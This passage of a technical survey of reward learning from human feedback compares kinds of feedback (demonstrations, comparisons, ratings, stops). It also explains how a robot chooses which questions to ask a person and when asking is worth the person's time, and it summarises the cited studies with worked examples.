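The robot's rule for choosing questions also slightly favoured demonstrations. It scored a demonstration by the average number of candidates it would leave, but scored a comparison by the number left after the less helpful answer. If a comparison splits the candidates 60 to 40, it leaves 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them on average, but the rule counts it as leaving 60%. The robot may therefore have switched to comparisons a little later than it should have. The experiment also assumes that demonstrations and comparisons take equal effort, and because every answer is correct, it can't show whether people give one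 more reliably than the other.

### Demonstrations first

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had already fixed this order by hand. Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a rough posterior over reward weights and then refines it with comparisons. The person ranks two new trajectories alongside her demonstration, and if she prefers one of the new ones, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. This way, she always has at least one reasonable option.

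Palan and colleagues had two reasons for not relying on demonstrations alone. People find it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints, so their demonstrations are often poor. Even a good demonstration may not show what the person wants. They cite a study in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves did.

In simulation, DemPref learned more efficiently than a standard method that used only comparisons. Palan and colleagues then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm on a reaching task, which took each person about 30 minutes. The participants rated DemPref as better at learning the behaviour they wanted than a standard method that used only demonstrations, and they preferred using it. This evidence is valuable because real people trained a real robot, but their ratings measure satisfaction, not regret. The study also doesn't show whether 30 minutes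 of comparisons alone would have worked as well.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, give a proof that supports the order. Let D be the demonstrations and q the answer to a question. The total information about the reward splits into two parts:

I(θ; D, q) = I(θ; D) + I(θ; q | D)

The first part is the same no matter when the demonstrations arrive. The second part depends on which question the robot asks, and a robot that has already seen the demonstrations can choose the question that makes this part largest.

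Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the owner minds it crossing the clover or whether she minds it crossing the flowers, and all four combinations are equally likely. Her daily walk will show whether she minds the clover, and the robot can ask her one question. Before the walk, each question appears to provide 1 bit. If the robot asks about the clover then, the walk adds nothing, and it ends up with 1 bit. If it waits until after the walk, it knows to ask about the flowers and ends up with 2 bits. A robot that could predict that the walk would show whether she minds the clover could ask about the flowers first and also end up with 2 bits.

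The argument works for a single question but needs an extra assumption for several, because the robot picks each question for its immediate information gain, which doesn't always produce the best series. Bıyık and colleagues note that this method has no theoretical guarantee.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes demonstrations followed by comparisons as the most efficient order for gathering data. This claim is only about order, so it doesn't show that a demonstration is always worth the time. If a demonstration takes an hour and a robot could learn the same from ten minutes of comparisons, its owner should skip the demonstration.

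### Six types of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared more types of feedback on harder tasks in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They used ten simulated tasks: six in which a jointed body learns to move, one with a robot arm and three with cars in traffic. Programs with access to the true reward, or to agents trained on it, provided all the feedback.

| Feedback | What the program provided | What the reward model learned to do |
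|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip | Predict the score |
| Comparison | The better of two clips | Prefer that clip |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert agent | Prefer it to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a clip | Prefer it to the original |
| Description | The average true reward of a group of similar steps | Predict the average |
| Descriptive comparison | The better of two such groups | Prefer that group |

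Each dataset had 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups of similar steps. For each type, Metz and colleagues trained a reward model, a neural network that predicts the reward, and then trained an agent to maximise its predictions. They repeated this with five datasets.

Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally led to the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. In three of the tasks, agents trained on some types of feedback matched the expert. In others, including the swimming task, agents trained on feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Ordinary comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, had no general advantage.

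Descriptions succeeded largely because of how Metz and colleagues defined them. The 10,000 clips contain up to 500,000 steps, so each of the 10,000 groups averages the true reward of about 50 steps. The reward model is therefore trained on something close to the true reward for each small region of the task, whereas a rating reduces a whole clip to a number from 1 to 10. A person watching a simulated body run couldn't easily give the average reward for a cluster of joint positions and movements. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be challenging.

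Demonstrations had the opposite problem, because the reward model learned from them only that the expert's clip was better than random behaviour. This leaves out most of what the expert's individual choices could reveal. The results for demonstrations therefore depend on how they were used as well as on what they contain.

Metz and colleagues also added errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions changed least, while those trained on ratings or comparisons matched the true reward much less closely. Moderate errors in corrections sometimes led to better agents. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors mostly affected pairs of similar clips and led the model to rely more on clearer differences.

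Finally, they averaged the predictions of all six reward models, both with equal weights and with more weight on the more confident models. In one running task, the average matched the best single model. In a walking task, it did no better than the typical single model, and sometimes did worse.

### Four types in one posterior

Baur and colleagues put all the feedback into a single posterior instead, here from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. They tested their method, MAVRL, on three small grid worlds, called cliff, sparse and trap, and on three standard control tasks: swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). All the feedback was simulated, with some random error. The amounts were:

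| Feedback | Each grid world | Acrobot and CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| Ratings | 64 | 256 | 256 |
| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| Stops | 256 | 64 | 256 |
| All four together | 385 | 580 | 800 |

A stop here means a clip that the simulated supervisor watched and could interrupt. Some clips ended without an interruption.

Each type of oversight left a different pattern of uncertainty in the grid worlds. Demonstrations reduced the model's uncertainty along the expert's path but left the rewards in most of the grid unknown. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the model to assign high rewards to places that agents often passed through. Ratings identified the goal without revealing much about the area around it. Stops identified places to avoid but gave little information about which way to go.

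Baur and colleagues trained an agent on each learned reward and scored the agent by the true reward, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for an approximately optimal agent. They averaged the scores over ten runs. In a second test, they gave every type and combination of feedback the same nominal total, 64 pieces in each grid world.

| Feedback | Cliff, first budget | Cliff, 64 in total | Sparse, first budget | Sparse, 64 in total | Trap, first budget | Trap, 64 in total |
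|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 59 | 80 | 70 | 78 | 75 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 45 | 95 | 61 | 47 | 45 |
| Ratings | 41 | 62 | 59 | 65 | 60 | 59 |
| Stops | 84 | 17 | 90 | 15 | 46 | 42 |
| All four | 100 | 62 | 100 | 53 | 95 | 46 |

With 256 clips to watch, stops were the best single type of feedback on cliff and second best on sparse, but with 64 they were by far the worst on both. The advantage of using all four types also disappeared in the grid worlds. Under the first budget, a robot with all four types had about six times as much feedback as one with comparisons alone, so its higher score doesn't show that variety helped.

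Some combinations also did well under the equal budget. Demonstrations combined with ratings scored 99 on cliff and 88 on sparse, better than any single type. On trap, comparisons combined with ratings scored 76, about the same as comparisons alone.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much. Ratings had a budget of 64 in both tests, yet their score on cliff rose from 41 to 62. The score for demonstrations fell from 80 to 45, and a smaller number of demonstrations can't be the reason, because the first test used only one. Baur and colleagues tuned the learning method separately for each test, and the standard errors on cliff and sparse are often 10 points or more. The tuning and the standard errors could explain most of the smaller gaps, but the collapse in the score for stops is too large for that.

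Among the control tasks, Acrobot and CartPole were too easy to show differences between the types under the equal budget, since every type alone scored at least 98. The types did differ on LunarLander. Demonstrations alone scored 116, better than an agent trained on the true reward, while stops scored 69, ratings 57 and comparisons 48. All four together scored 112. Demonstrations were capped at about 32 in the control tasks, so even this test didn't use equal numbers of every type.

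Baur and colleagues also compared their joint posterior with an average of separately trained reward models. The average scored 55 on cliff, 47 on trap and 60 on LunarLander, while the joint posterior scored 100, 95 and 94 with the first budget. Separately trained models can differ in scale and shaping, so averaging them can mix incompatible numbers. This may also be why the average of six models in Metz and colleagues' study was unreliable.

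When one type of feedback was much less reliable than assumed, the other types usually made up for it. The combination kept at least 90% of its score on cliff and sparse when the unreliable type was comparisons, ratings or stops, but fell to 38 on cliff and 50 on sparse when it was demonstrations. A robot that combines evidence can still depend heavily on one source, in this case a single demonstration.

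### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The simplest budget is a number of queries. It suits a supervisor whose main burden is being interrupted, because each query is then about equally burdensome. But it favours activities that take a lot of work per query, such as demonstrations.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person must watch two trajectories to make a comparison but only one to give a rating. Clips in Baur and colleagues' grid worlds are ten steps long, so under the equal budget, 64 comparisons require watching 1,280 steps and 64 ratings require 640. Under the first budget, the 256 clips for stops contain up to 2,560 steps.

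Kharyal and colleagues tested a new method for learning from ratings. It takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model until the ranking agrees with the ratings. They compared it with an older rating method and three comparison methods on six simulated robot tasks, counting one rating or one comparison as one piece of feedback. The new method learned significantly faster than all four others in three tasks and reached a higher final reward in four. Each comparison requires viewing two trajectories and each rating only one, so a budget based on viewing time would probably make ratings look even better. But the new method also beat the older rating method, so its results reflect the learning rule as well as the type of feedback.

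Human minutes are usually the most useful budget for a supervisor, and they can reverse a ranking. Suppose the owner's feedback had these costs and yields:

| Activity | Information per item | Time per item | Information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3 bits | 5 minutes | 0.6 bits |
| Comparison | 0.5 bits | 30 seconds | 1 bit |
| Rating | 0.4 bits | 15 seconds | 1.6 bits |

In this invented example, demonstrations rank first per item but last per minute. Baur and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation. In LunarLander, 32 demonstrations led to a score of 116, while 256 ratings led to 57 and 256 comparisons to 48. If a demonstration took eight times as long as a rating or a comparison, all three sets would take the same time, and demonstrations would still be far ahead. However, a trained agent provided the demonstrations, and a person landing the spacecraft by hand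 might crash it.

Simulated studies can't show how demanding each activity is for people, because a program takes no human time and makes only the mistakes its designer gives it. The half hour in Palan and colleagues' study covers demonstrations and comparisons together, so it doesn't give a separate time for each. Kharyal and colleagues asked eight people for 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks. The participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, and agents trained on their ratings did almost as well as agents trained on simulated ones. The participants didn't make comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons take less effort, but Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found ratings less demanding.

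When comparing types of feedback, error rates matter as much as the time people spend, because people may be more reliable at some types than at others. An experiment that gives every type the same error rate would miss any such difference. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study used between 4 and 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true reward. A simulated rater with fixed cut-offs would not reproduce either behaviour.

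Researchers could also collect each type of feedback until it had removed the same number of bits of uncertainty about the reward, and then compare the robots' regret. This would separate how much an activity reveals from how useful the information is. But many reward models built from neural networks don't have a posterior from which to calculate bits.

Whichever unit researchers choose, they also need to use the same learning method for every activity and choose the questions for each with equal care. If they test a well-chosen comparison against a random demonstration, the result depends partly on how they chose the questions.

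### Which findings recur

The strongest recurring result is that demonstrations and judgements of recorded behaviour work well together. Jeon and colleagues found this with faultless answers, Palan and colleagues with people, and Baur and colleagues in two grid worlds under an equal budget. The judgements were comparisons in the first two studies and ratings in the third, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on using comparisons. Much less evidence supports adding further types of feedback while keeping the total amount the same.

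Several experiments also show an early advantage for demonstrations, though with more exceptions. Jeon and colleagues found one, as did Larian and colleagues in experiments with small random samples, and the LunarLander results suggest the same. But all three measured oversight in items instead of minutes and used skilled simulated demonstrators. On trap, demonstrations did worse than comparisons under both budgets.

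Two studies also show that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better agent. Metz and colleagues trained agents that moved a simulated human body almost as well as the expert, although their reward models matched the true reward poorly. In a task with a four-legged body, the reward models matched the true reward closely, but the agents still fell short of the expert. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards in a way that ignores scale and shaping. On cliff, under the first budget, demonstrations with stops produced a reward slightly further from the true one than comparisons alone did (0.63 against 0.61), but led to a score of 99 instead of 59. Ranking activities by how well they recover the reward may therefore mislead someone who only needs a good agent for one task.

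The rank of any single feedback type depends much more on the set-up. Stops fell from near the top to the bottom when Baur and colleagues cut the number of clips from 256 to 64, and descriptions did well in a study that took them directly from the true reward. A supervisor can't use either result to decide how to spend an hour until someone measures how long people take to give that kind of feedback and how often they get it wrong.

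## Choosing which question to ask

Random questions can waste a person's time. In Larian and colleagues' grids with lava, most randomly drawn comparisons revealed nothing about the weight on lava. A robot that keeps a posterior can avoid such questions, because it can estimate beforehand how much each one is likely to teach it. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning.

### One question at a time

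Ideally, the robot would plan a whole series of questions that together reveal as much as possible. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out that finding the best series is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Robots therefore usually choose greedily, picking each question as if it were the last:

1. Draw a few hundred or thousand reward hypotheses at random from the posterior.
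2. List the questions the robot could ask, such as pairs of trajectories to compare.
3. For each question, calculate how likely each answer is under each sampled hypothesis, and use this to estimate the question's information gain.
4. Ask the question with the highest score.
5. Update the posterior on the answer and go back to step 1.

With M samples, the estimated information gain of a question Q is

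(1/M) Σ_q Σ_θ P(q | Q, θ) · log₂( P(q | Q, θ) / P̄(q | Q) )

where q runs over the possible answers, θ over the samples, and P̄(q | Q) is the average probability of the answer across the samples. A question scores well if some hypotheses make an answer much more likely than others do. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random actions and searched this list for the best question.

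The person has to wait between questions while the robot updates what it has learned and chooses the next one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reduces the waiting by having the robot choose several questions before each update. The ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical, so the robot also has to make the batch varied. In a user study, ten people each answered 150 questions in each of two simulated tasks, in batches of ten, and the robot learned recognisably different driving and throwing styles from them.

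### What greedy choice gives up

Suppose the robot does not know whether the owner minds it crossing the clover or whether she minds it crossing the flowers. It gives a probability of 0.3 to her minding each, independently of the other, and she always answers its questions correctly.

| Question | Probability of "yes" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Do you mind if I cross the clover? | 0.30 | 0.88 bits |
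| Do you mind if I cross the flowers? | 0.30 | 0.88 bits |
| Do you mind if I cross either of them? | 0.51 | 1.00 bits |

A greedy robot first asks whether she minds it crossing either the clover or the flowers. If she says no, it has nothing left to learn. If she says yes, it asks about the clover, and may still be unsure about the flowers. It gains 1.50 bits on average over the two questions. A robot that planned both questions together would ask about the clover and the flowers separately, and would gain all 1.76 bits.

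The greedy robot does better if the owner is willing to keep answering until the robot is certain. It then needs 1.81 questions on average, because it can stop if the first answer is "no", while the robot that asks separately always needs two. Greedy choice is therefore most likely to give worse results when the number of questions is fixed and small.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that if the greedy robot asks as many questions as the best series contains, it gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that series' information. If it asks three times as many, it gets at least 95%. The proof relies on diminishing returns, because the robot learns less from an answer, on average, when it already has other answers. It also assumes a finite list of questions and no sampling error.

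This guarantee may be weaker than it looks, because the proof uses a theorem about choosing a fixed set of items, while both the robot and the best plan it is compared with can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a later paper by most of the same researchers, claims no such guarantee.

### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses an older scoring rule, in which the robot asks the comparison it expects to remove the most volume from the feasible reward region. In simulated driving, this rule found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

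If every answer is correct, the rule makes good sense. The best comparison splits the region in half, and any answer then rules out half of the hypotheses. But real answers are noisy, so an answer only makes some hypotheses less likely. The update multiplies each hypothesis's probability by P(q | Q, θ), and the volume removed is whatever probability this takes away before the robot rescales the total to 1. Its expected size is

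1 − Σ_q P̄(q | Q)²

A question's score depends only on how evenly the robot's predictions are split between the answers. For a question with two options, the highest possible score is ½, and any question whose answers the robot considers equally likely gets it.

In the garden, the robot could ask the owner whether she prefers the road or the shortcut across the flower bed. It could also ask whether she prefers the path to the left of the birdbath or the path to the right. Those two paths have the same reward under every hypothesis.

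| Question | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Road or shortcut? | 0.47 | 0.50 bits |
| Left or right of the birdbath? | 0.50 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises volume removal asks about the birdbath, although the answer can't teach it anything. Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that if the robot shows the person K copies of the same trajectory and asks which is best, the question always gets the maximum score of 1 − 1/K. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the robot's search for the highest-scoring question usually stops at another question that happens to be more informative.

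### Questions that a person can answer

Information gain avoids this problem without any extra term for how easy a question is. It can be rewritten as

I(θ; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − Σ_θ P(θ) · H(q | Q, θ)

where H(q | Q) is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and H(q | Q, θ) is how uncertain the answer would still be if the robot knew her reward. The best question is one where the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. For the birdbath, both terms are 1 bit and cancel. For the road and the shortcut, they are 0.95 bits and 0.45 bits, which leaves the 0.50 bits in the table.

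Volume removal can also choose a poor question when the options differ. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' examples, a household robot is learning how fast its user wants it to move its arm, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be her favourite. Volume removal can lead it to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which splits the range in half even though she can't see the difference between the two speeds.

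A much easier question, whether she prefers 2 or 8 metres per second, also divides her possible favourites at 5, so it gets the same volume-removal score of ½. If the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from her favourite speed, and β = 1, this question provides about 0.76 bits of information, compared with 0.007 bits for 4.9 or 5.1. If her favourite is 3, for example, she will almost always pick 2 over 8, but her choice between 4.9 and 5.1 is close to random.

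Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, with 100 random reward functions. Information gain learned the reward faster in all four. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially the early ones. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer got the top score, but information gain still performed better.

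They then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve about a real robot arm that reached for things among obstacles. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced a question. The results were:

- Participants found the questions from information gain easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005).
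- They were less often unable to tell the options apart, and the difference was significant for driving and tossing.
- At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, they watched the behaviour that each rule had led the robot to learn, and significantly preferred the behaviour from information gain (p < 0.05).

The last result matters most for reward learning, since a question can be easy to answer and still teach the robot little. The researchers left the real robot out of that test because computing its best trajectory would have taken too long. Participants had also ranked the task's features at the start to encourage consistency, so their answers may have been less noisy than those of ordinary users. The robot can use information gain to identify easy questions only if its model of the person is roughly right.

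### Asking what separates good policies

An easy, informative question can still be about something that won't affect what the robot does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food in a small maze. It has time for only four moves and can ask a person to rate any of four foods. Only two plans could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A robot designed to learn the whole reward function asks about all four.

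Lindner and colleagues reject the obvious fix of choosing the question that reveals the most about which policy is best. The robot would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, and there are usually far too many. This approach would also ignore how much reward a wrong choice would lose, as does any method that only counts bits of information about the best action.

Their alternative, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), adds a step before the choice of question:

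1. Draw several reward hypotheses from the posterior and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Pick the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that reveals the most about that difference, V(π₁) − V(π₂).
4. Update the posterior, and recompute the candidates from time to time.

When the robot's beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, or bell-shaped, the most uncertain difference is the one with the largest variance, and the best question is the one that leaves the least variance. Variance depends on the size of the rewards as well as their probabilities, so using it would help the robot that ties a ribbon round its parcel. That robot asked about the ribbon's colour because it would get 2 bits of information from the answer, and only 1 from asking about the flower bed. The difference in value between crossing the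 flower bed with a red ribbon and going round it with a blue one has a variance of 36.02, of which 36 comes from the flower bed and 0.02 from the ribbon. A robot that used variance would therefore ask about the flower bed.

The question that reduces variance most may still not be the most valuable one to ask. Suppose again that there is a one-half chance that the owner doesn't mind, a one-quarter chance that crossing carries a penalty of 10 and a one-quarter chance that the penalty is 100. Asking whether the penalty is 100 would cut the expected variance from 1,825 to 24, while asking whether she minds at all would cut it only to 1,013. A robot that chose questions by variance would therefore ask whether the penalty is 100, although it would take the road whatever she answered. Asking whether she minds is worth 1. These beliefs are far from Gaussian, so the example is a hard test of the rule,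 but it shows why a designer should check that the approximation fits.

Lindner and colleagues compared IDRL with plain information gain about the reward, using simulated answers throughout. The biggest gains were in two corridor tasks, where a jointed robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The robot received ratings for 20 clips, and its regret afterwards was:

| How the robot chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
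|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Plain information gain | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates computed once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Plain information gain did no better than random choice here, because it spread its questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's questions first covered places near the start, then places farther along as the robot learned to go farther. IDRL found much better policies, though it did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall.

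IDRL's advantage was smaller in the driving simulator that Sadigh and colleagues introduced, where it did only slightly better than plain information gain. A version with a neural network as its reward model was also tested on eight standard movement tasks, with 1,400 comparisons in each. On average it learned significantly faster than the alternatives, but in a few tasks it did worse than random questions.

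IDRL also needs more computation, because it keeps training new policies. A corridor run took about 40 hours with frequent updates, compared with two or three hours for the simpler rules. That is reasonable if an expert's time is expensive and computer time is cheap. A drawback that is harder to avoid is that IDRL learns only what matters in the current environment. Lindner and colleagues warn that its reward model may not generalise well, and suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

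A robot can also choose questions while it is acting. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a simulated car that comes up behind another vehicle and asks whether the user would rather slow down or overtake, because the best move depends on how aggressively the user likes to drive. In simulation, the paper's method needed fewer questions than two alternatives and scored higher on average. In a study with real users, it had the best results on every measure. It significantly beat random questions on all the subjective measures, but significantly beat an uncertainty-based rule on only one.

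### Choosing among reward functions

In the methods described so far, the person rates or compares behaviour. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the robot instead asks her to choose among reward functions. The method builds on the inverse reward design of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a robot treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants.

The paper's example is a program that buys flights for Alice. She likes cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's reward function until it picks the flight she wants from a list, which is a non-stop flight for $7. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys her one from the next list. Inverse reward design doesn't fully solve this, because her reward function is evidence only that she liked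 the $7 flight best, not of how she would rank the other flights.

The robot can get that evidence by restricting Alice's choice. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would make the program buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither function, but she picks the one that leads to the daytime flight, so the robot learns that avoiding a night in the air is worth more than $2 to her.

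Small menus reveal more in the long run for the same reason. A faultless designer who picks the best of five reward functions can give only five possible answers, but if the robot asks her about pairs, it can eventually learn which of the 120 possible rankings is hers. A small menu also removes most of the computation that makes inverse reward design slow, because the denominator of the choice formula covers only the functions on the menu.

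The robot also builds each menu greedily, adding one reward function at a time and choosing the one that most increases the menu's information gain. With a pool of 100 functions and menus of five, it scores about 500 menus instead of more than 75 million. In the experiments, the greedy menus did as well as the best of 10,000 random ones.

Comparing two whole reward functions may be hard if they differ in many ways. The paper therefore also proposes questions in which the robot fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the remaining one or few. She could do this by moving a slider and watching how the behaviour changes.

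The researchers tested both types on simulated flight shopping and on a grid with hot objects to approach and cold ones to avoid. They asked a simulated designer 20 questions and then measured regret in 100 new environments. Small random menus beat the original method after as few as five questions, although a larger menu was better for the first question. Choosing the menus by information gain reduced regret substantially further. Its advantage over random menus grew with time, because little uncertainty remained in the later questions and a random menu was unlikely to reduce it.

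These results assume that the designer answers large menus as accurately as small ones, which the paper calls unrealistic. The researchers expected people to choose more accurately from small menus but didn't test this. Like the original method, this one can't learn about a feature absent from the training environment.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Greedy selection depends on the posterior accurately representing the robot's uncertainty, which it may not do after a set of demonstrations. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee might concentrate on keeping the mug away from her laptop and forget how close it comes to her body. The robot could then become fairly sure that she doesn't mind the mug passing close to her, and it would use its early questions to correct that mistake.

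Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the posterior before the questions begin. They use an earlier method to sort the features of the task into those the person taught well, those she left underspecified and those that are irrelevant. It detects underspecified features from how much they vary in the demonstrations, and a language model picks out the irrelevant ones. Merker and colleagues then approximate the posterior by a Gaussian and edit it:

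| Feature | What the robot believes about its weight before asking |
|---|---|
| Well taught | What it learned from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Nothing, so every value is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Close to zero |

They call the result an informed prior. The robot still chooses questions by ordinary information gain, but nearly all its uncertainty is now about the underspecified features, so it asks about those. It can also explain the question by saying it is unsure about the distance to the person and asking her to focus on that. When it does, it models her answer using only the features it told her to consider.

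Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two cluttered scenes, with one or two underspecified features and ten demonstrations. They scored the learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. The informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and missing features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. The Gaussian approximation on its own did worse than the standard method, so the improvement came from the edits.

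In simulation, explanations helped at first when one feature was underspecified, but the score later fell. The simulated person was ignoring every other feature, so her answers contained no evidence about how to balance that feature against the others. Adding explanations to the standard method made it perform worse.

Results were more favourable in the user study, where twelve people worked with all four combinations of prior and explanation, answering ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks. Both the informed prior (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001) and the explanations (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when the other was present (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002).

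The difference between the simulation and the study probably comes from attention. The simulated person considered every feature even without an explanation. Real people can't easily watch four features at once, so telling them where to look can make their answers more accurate.

With explanations, participants also found the questions easier (p = 0.002), understood their purpose better (p = 0.026) and reported a lower workload (p = 0.002). They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly prefer having explanations. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

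Merker and colleagues tested the questions under favourable conditions. They told the robot which features were underspecified, so it never had to detect them, and they told participants which goals to pursue. In the simulations, treating a well-taught feature as underspecified made the robot discard correct information, and it needed several answers to recover.

They also compared the workload with that of twelve other people who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was far less physically demanding (3.8 against 31.7 on the workload scale, p = 0.002), but overall workload did not differ significantly (17.4 against 24.2). When they excluded physical effort, the scores were closer (20.1 against 22.7).

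## Deciding when to ask, if oversight has a price

The rules for choosing a question identify the best one available, but not whether its answer is worth the owner's time. If the designer assigns a penalty for using that time, the robot has to weigh the penalty for asking now against the better decisions the answer could lead to later.

### The price of a question in the garden

In the flower bed example, crossing the bed gives a reward of +2 or −10 with equal probability, and taking the road gives 0. Asking the owner which route she prefers raises the expected reward of one delivery by 0.70. If the question carries a penalty of 3 in the same units, it isn't worth asking for a single delivery.

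But the robot can use the answer on every later delivery too. If n deliveries remain and it asks only once, its expected net gain is

0.70 · n − 3

The net value of asking is −0.2 with four deliveries left and +0.5 with five, so asking is worthwhile only if the robot has at least five chances left to cross. If it discounts each delivery by a factor of 0.9, it needs six. With a discount factor below about 0.77, asking is never worthwhile, however many deliveries are left.

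The robot should also ask at the start or not at all. Each delivery it makes before asking wastes 0.70. If the question isn't worth 3 now, it won't be later, because the robot will have learned nothing new and will have fewer deliveries left.

A second question is worth asking only if more deliveries remain than the first question required. If the owner has answered "round", a second answer would add only 0.26 per delivery, so at least twelve deliveries must remain. If she has answered "shortcut", no single further answer would make the robot change its route, so asking just one more question has no value.

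### Asking when every action is risky

Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy (2012), in *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement*, proposed a rule for when to ask that requires less planning ahead. Their agent is uncertain about the reward and about how the world works, and it can ask an expert which action to take. It might be a robot that takes spoken commands through a noisy microphone. They argue that people often know what they want a robot to do but can't express it accurately as a number.

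Let θ stand for a hypothesis about both the reward and the world, and a*_θ for the best action under it. The expected loss of an action a is

L(a) = Σ_θ P(θ | D) · [ Q_θ(a*_θ) − Q_θ(a) ]

The agent finds the action with the smallest expected loss. If that loss is greater than the cost of asking, it asks. Otherwise it takes the action.

In the garden, the expected loss is 1 for taking the road and 5 for crossing, so the robot asks only if asking reduces its reward by less than 1.

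This makes the agent sensitive to the size of the danger as well as to its own uncertainty. If every available action might be a disaster, the smallest expected loss is high and the agent asks. If the same action is best under all the likely hypotheses, that loss is zero and the agent doesn't ask, even if the hypotheses differ in every other way. The agent also learns from the expert's answer about dangers it hasn't experienced, because the actions she didn't recommend are probably worse.

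The rule has two weaknesses in the garden example. First, it assumes that the uncertainty will be gone at the next step, so it counts only the loss from the present action. At a price of 3, the robot would take the road on each of a hundred deliveries without asking and lose 1 on average each time, although a single question would have gained it about 67. Second, the rule assumes that the owner is always right. At a price of 0.80, the robot would ask before its last delivery, when the owner's noisy answer is worth only 0.70. Doshi-Velez and colleagues chose this approximation because planning ahead over all the possible models is intractable.

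### Paying to see the reward

In active reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward after every action but sees it only if it incurs a fee, c. The agent aims to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it didn't see, minus the fees. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016. One of their examples is a clinical trial, where finding out how a patient is doing may require an expensive test.

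They start with a bandit problem with K actions, or arms, whose average rewards the agent doesn't know. If the best arm's average is μ*, the regret over n rounds is

Regret = E[ Σ_t ( μ* − R_t + c · Q_t ) ]

where R_t is the reward in round t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent paid to see it and 0 otherwise.

In the worst case, this regret grows in proportion to n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) for an ordinary bandit, because telling two similar arms apart adds more regret when the agent pays for observations. If the arms' averages differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation of the worse arm adds only Δ to the regret, so the total is about 1/Δ. Never finding out which arm is better adds up to n · Δ. The agent does worst when these two amounts are equal, at Δ = n^(−1/2), and its regret is then about n^(1/2). When the agent pays a fee c, every observation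 adds c to the regret however similar the arms are, so the total is about c/Δ². This equals n · Δ when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), which gives a regret of about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 in an ordinary bandit and 10,000 when the agent has to pay.

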